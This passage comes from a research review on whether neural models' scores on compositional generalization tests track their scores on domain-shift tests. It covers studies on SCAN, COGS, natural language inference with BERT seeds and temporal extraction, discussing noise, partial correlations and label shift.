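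The study compared two recurrent networks, a transformer, T5, BART and Neural-BTG, a system designed for composition. It used 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, including some ordinary in-distribution splits. The average concurrence across the 153 pairs of splits was 0.22. Without ties, this would mean that two splits on average rank about 61% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the study's threshold for high concurrence.

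Part of the disagreement is noise. Concurrence between a split and itself, across training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, averaged 0.76, so two different tests can't be expected to agree much better than that. Close scores make the problem worse. The TMCD splits of GeoQuery and Spider rank all six systems in the same order by average score, but this pair is not among the ten with high concurrence. Four of the six systems score within about two points of one another on GeoQuery's TMCD split, so small changes between runs can easily reorder them.

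Noise can't account for the whole difference between 0.22 and 0.76. Sun and colleagues looked for other causes by grouping the pairs:

| Pairs of splits | Average concurrence |
|---|---|
| Both from human-written data | 0.54 |
| Both from generated data | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different splitting method | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same splitting method | 0.32 |

Concurrence was slightly higher between two splits of the same dataset than between two splits made by the same method from different datasets. With a length split added for COGS, all four datasets had one. Concurrence between these length splits ranged from −0.09 to 0.54 and averaged 0.16, which suggests that generalizing to longer sentences is not a single skill.

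In five of the ten pairs with high concurrence, one of the two splits is in-distribution. For example, GeoQuery's standard split had a concurrence of 0.84 with Spider's template split. We would expect this if general ability, especially from pretraining, produces much of the agreement. Sun and colleagues did not calculate partial correlations, so their results don't show how much agreement would remain after controlling for general ability.

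They also took their Spider splits from Shaw and colleagues, who used the same databases for training and testing. None of the 18 splits therefore tests new domains. The study provides only indirect evidence about how the two abilities are related, by showing that a correlation with one compositional test may not hold for another.

Another experiment found a similar division within compositional generalization. Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, trained six network designs from scratch to answer questions about colored letters on a grid. A simple question might be whether the grid contains an orange "t". They then tested the networks on three changes from training: more irrelevant letters on the grid, new arrangements of familiar questions, and questions with more levels of "if … then … else".

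Some networks used a mechanism called cross-attention, which selects the parts of the grid to use based on the question. These networks did very well with extra letters and reasonably well with new arrangements. Making an ordinary transformer larger also helped with both. But no network of any size or design succeeded on the more deeply nested questions. In this experiment, success with extra letters accompanied success with one kind of composition (new arrangements) but not the other (deeper nesting). Extra letters on a grid are not a new domain, so Ito and colleagues did not test the relationship between composition and domain shift.

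### Comparing scores within one training run

Models vary in size, design and pretraining, and a partial correlation based on in-distribution scores may not account for all these differences. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, avoided this problem by following a single model during fine-tuning. At several points, they recorded its score on an in-distribution test and seven out-of-distribution tests. They then predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score and correlated the residuals, as above, but fitted flexible curves instead of straight lines. Straight lines gave similar results.

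The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The study used eight inference datasets and trained models on either SNLI or MNLI, with at most 128 examples. The models were four sizes of OPT and three sizes of OLMo2, from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters.

Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. The same two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models or depend clearly on the training dataset. They conclude that the relationship between two tests depends on the model and its training data as well as on the tests themselves.

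Some of this inconsistency may be due to scores near chance. After training on MNLI, all four OPT models got 46–49% on the PAWS test and 50–51% on the WNLI test, where guessing would give 50%. When a model is guessing, its score and residuals change mostly at random from one checkpoint to the next. This explanation works less well for OLMo2, whose largest version got 67% on PAWS and 68% on WNLI.

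None of the eight datasets was built as a compositional split. SciTail comes closest to a new domain, because its sentences are about science. Many HANS examples rearrange the words of a sentence, which makes it the closest to a compositional test, but its designers did not withhold particular combinations from training. The results are a good reason not to substitute one out-of-distribution test for another, but they don't show how compositional and domain generalization are related.

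### Luck in a single training run

Even two copies of the same model can generalize very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small final layer that outputs the answer.

Every copy answered between 83.6% and 84.8% of ordinary MNLI questions correctly. On HANS, their accuracy varied widely in one category, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first and does not follow from it. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Many copies had learned to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first, which usually works on MNLI.

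McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found the same problem in a test designed for composition. The researchers trained 5,000 recurrent networks to apply lookup tables one after another. Most failed on new sequences of tables, but a few generalized well. More recently, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* measured how accuracy on new combinations correlated with the variety of words and phrases in the training data. Many of the correlations were no larger than the differences between random starting points.

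A model's score can vary by chance between training runs, so if researchers train each model only once, the ranking will partly reflect chance. When this variation is unrelated across the two tests, it pushes the correlation toward zero, so a weak measured correlation between scores on composition and domain shift could understate the true one. Averaging several runs of each model reduces the problem. Gan and colleagues report one score per system and do not say how much it varies between runs, which is another reason for caution about the ten-parser calculation.

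Adjusting for in-distribution accuracy can't remove this kind of luck. The 100 copies of BERT differ by at most 1.2 points on ordinary MNLI questions, so their residuals on HANS are almost the same as their raw scores.

### The closest test in newer models

No published study seems to have tested the leading models of 2026 on both withheld combinations and withheld domains and correlated the scores. Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*. They prompted six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to find time expressions, such as "Monday", and words for events, such as "announced", in news articles. They used seven styles of prompt for each model, which gave them 42 configurations to rank.

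The domain test used clinical notes instead of news. In the compositional test, a model had to find times and events together, after separate tests on each. This tests composition in the sense of combining two tasks. It is much looser than COGS or a TMCD split because it doesn't withhold any combination of words or structures, and pretrained models have very likely seen similar requests.

For each type of expression, Iqbal and colleagues ranked the configurations on every test and compared the rankings. Configurations that did well on ordinary news sentences generally did well on the other tests too, except the clinical notes. For events, the ranking on clinical notes correlated negatively with the rankings on the other tests.

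They did not calculate partial correlations. The following figures are this reference's own calculations from their published scores, using ordinary (Pearson) correlations:

| Clinical notes compared with the joint task | Raw correlation | With the score on ordinary news accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding times | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Finding events | −0.39 | −0.36 |

For times, most of the positive relationship disappears, which is what we would expect if general ability had caused it. For events, the relationship is negative either way.

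However, the clinical event test changes the definition of an event as well as the subject. The most common event word in the news data is "said", while the clinical data count "admission", "discharge" and even "the floor" as events. A model that applies the news definition correctly will therefore miss many clinical events, and the models missed 67–80% of them. In Hupkes and colleagues' taxonomy, this is partly a label shift, because the rule for the correct answer changes along with the text.

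The change in definitions between news and clinical text may explain much of the negative correlation. When prompts contained worked examples from the news instead of a written definition, all six models improved on the joint task, by 2 to 26 points. On clinical events, five of the six got worse, by up to 19 points, probably because the examples taught them the news definition more firmly. On clinical times, where the definition changes less, four models improved and two stayed the same.

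Iqbal and colleagues rejected a related explanation because the correlations with clinical events were higher among prompts with examples than among those without. That comparison doesn't rule out the effect of adding examples, which appears only when we compare the same model with and without examples.

Using a larger model did not solve the problem either. With worked examples, the 123-billion-parameter version of Mistral got an F1 score of 82% on news events, compared with 68% for the 3-billion-parameter version. On clinical events, the larger model got 32% and the smaller one got 44%.

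The 42 configurations come from only six models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 42 separate models would. All six are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Their scores don't support the idea that one general skill explains success on both tests. However, a domain test with unchanged definitions and a compositional test with withheld combinations could give a different result.
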